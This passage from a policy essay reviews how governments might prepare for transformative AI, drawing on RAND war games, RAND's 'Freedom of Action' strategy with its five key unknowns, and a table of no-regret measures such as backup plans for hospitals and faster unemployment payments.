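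Governments can test such plans in advance. RAND's *Rethinking Social and Economic Policy Systems* describes a model that simulates people's lives so that American states can see how a redesigned safety net would affect families and public budgets.

### Plans for an emergency

A government might have only weeks to respond to mass layoffs or a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants face an imaginary crisis on the way to transformative AI and work out a response with a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every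 game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. Shenk, Girven and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

The games show what participants feared and where they lacked plans, but not how likely a crisis is. They are still useful because the missing plans are often simple to describe. A government could decide in advance who may order a data centre to shut down, how hospitals and banks would work without AI, and how to send money quickly to millions of people who lose their jobs.

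Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, diplomats should draft agreements beforehand. A crisis would also give leaders an excuse to take powers they don't want to give back, so an emergency plan should specify when those powers end and who can end them sooner.

### Paying to keep options open

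RAND's 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy extends this approach to American policy as a whole. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, explains that because nobody knows how the transition to superintelligence will go, RAND wants the United States to spend money now on being able to choose later. The strategy has four parts:

- make AI safer, protect people's ability to make their own decisions, and share the benefits
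- monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, and develop ways to verify agreements
- adapt the armed forces and other security institutions to AI
- help citizens, companies and governments respond, partly through emergency plans

RAND compares seven more specific strategies. Three aim for coexistence with advanced AI, through American dominance, joint development with China and others, or voluntary safeguards and preparation. Three aim to deny it, through a global moratorium, threats against foreign AI projects, or protected settlements for survivors if everything else fails. The last relies on markets and rapid development to make AI safe. Which is best depends on five unknowns:

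| Unknown | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building and using it is more attractive | Restrain it or protect people from it |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperate | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms |
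| Can a country suppress rival projects? | Deterrence is possible | Others can press ahead |

Paying for an option can make sense even if people will probably never use it. Suppose a system for verifying an AI treaty costs $10 billion, and having it ready in a crisis would be worth $500 billion more than building it late. The system is worth building if the chance of needing it is above 2%. Both figures are invented, but preparation usually costs much less than the disasters it might prevent.

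The strategy's weakness is that some options undermine others. If the United States prepares to sabotage Chinese AI projects, China will have less reason to join a shared one. Chasing a decisive lead could also use up the time that a moratorium would need. The government has to choose at some point, and it could end up keeping every option open to avoid doing so.

Clark, whose company Anthropic has an interest in AI policy, thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, which he compares to improving a car's engine without spending anything on brakes or seatbelts. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to preserve future choices, but without trying to win the race or slow AI down. Their approach would avoid some of the conflict between options but would give up the extra time a slowdown could bring.

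### What is worth doing anyway

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) recommends starting with "no-regret steps", which are worth taking whatever happens. The table shows whether the main proposals here would still be worthwhile if AI kept improving without an intelligence explosion.

| Measure | Worth doing without an explosion? |
|---|---|
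| AI expertise in government | Yes, because officials already have to buy and regulate AI |
| Backup plans for hospitals, banks and power grids | Yes, because cyberattacks and ordinary failures also disrupt them |
| Faster unemployment payments | Yes, because they also help in a recession |
| Independent checks on AI in armies and police forces | Yes, because even today's AI could help someone abuse power |
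| A public investment fund | Probably, if the government buys at reasonable prices and limits political interference |
| A large permanent income for everyone | Uncertain, because it would need high taxes while most people still had jobs |
| Open release of the most capable models | Depends on what they could help an attacker do |
| An AI Nanny | No, because it would impose global surveillance to prevent something that wasn't coming |

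*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes resilience and risk management central to a competitive national strategy, so these measures need not distract from developing AI. A government could start with the cheap ones and prepare the expensive ones without putting them into effect. For example, it could write the law for a universal income now and have payments begin only if workers' share of national income fell below a set level. Open release of a dangerous model can't work this way, because nobody can recall the copies.
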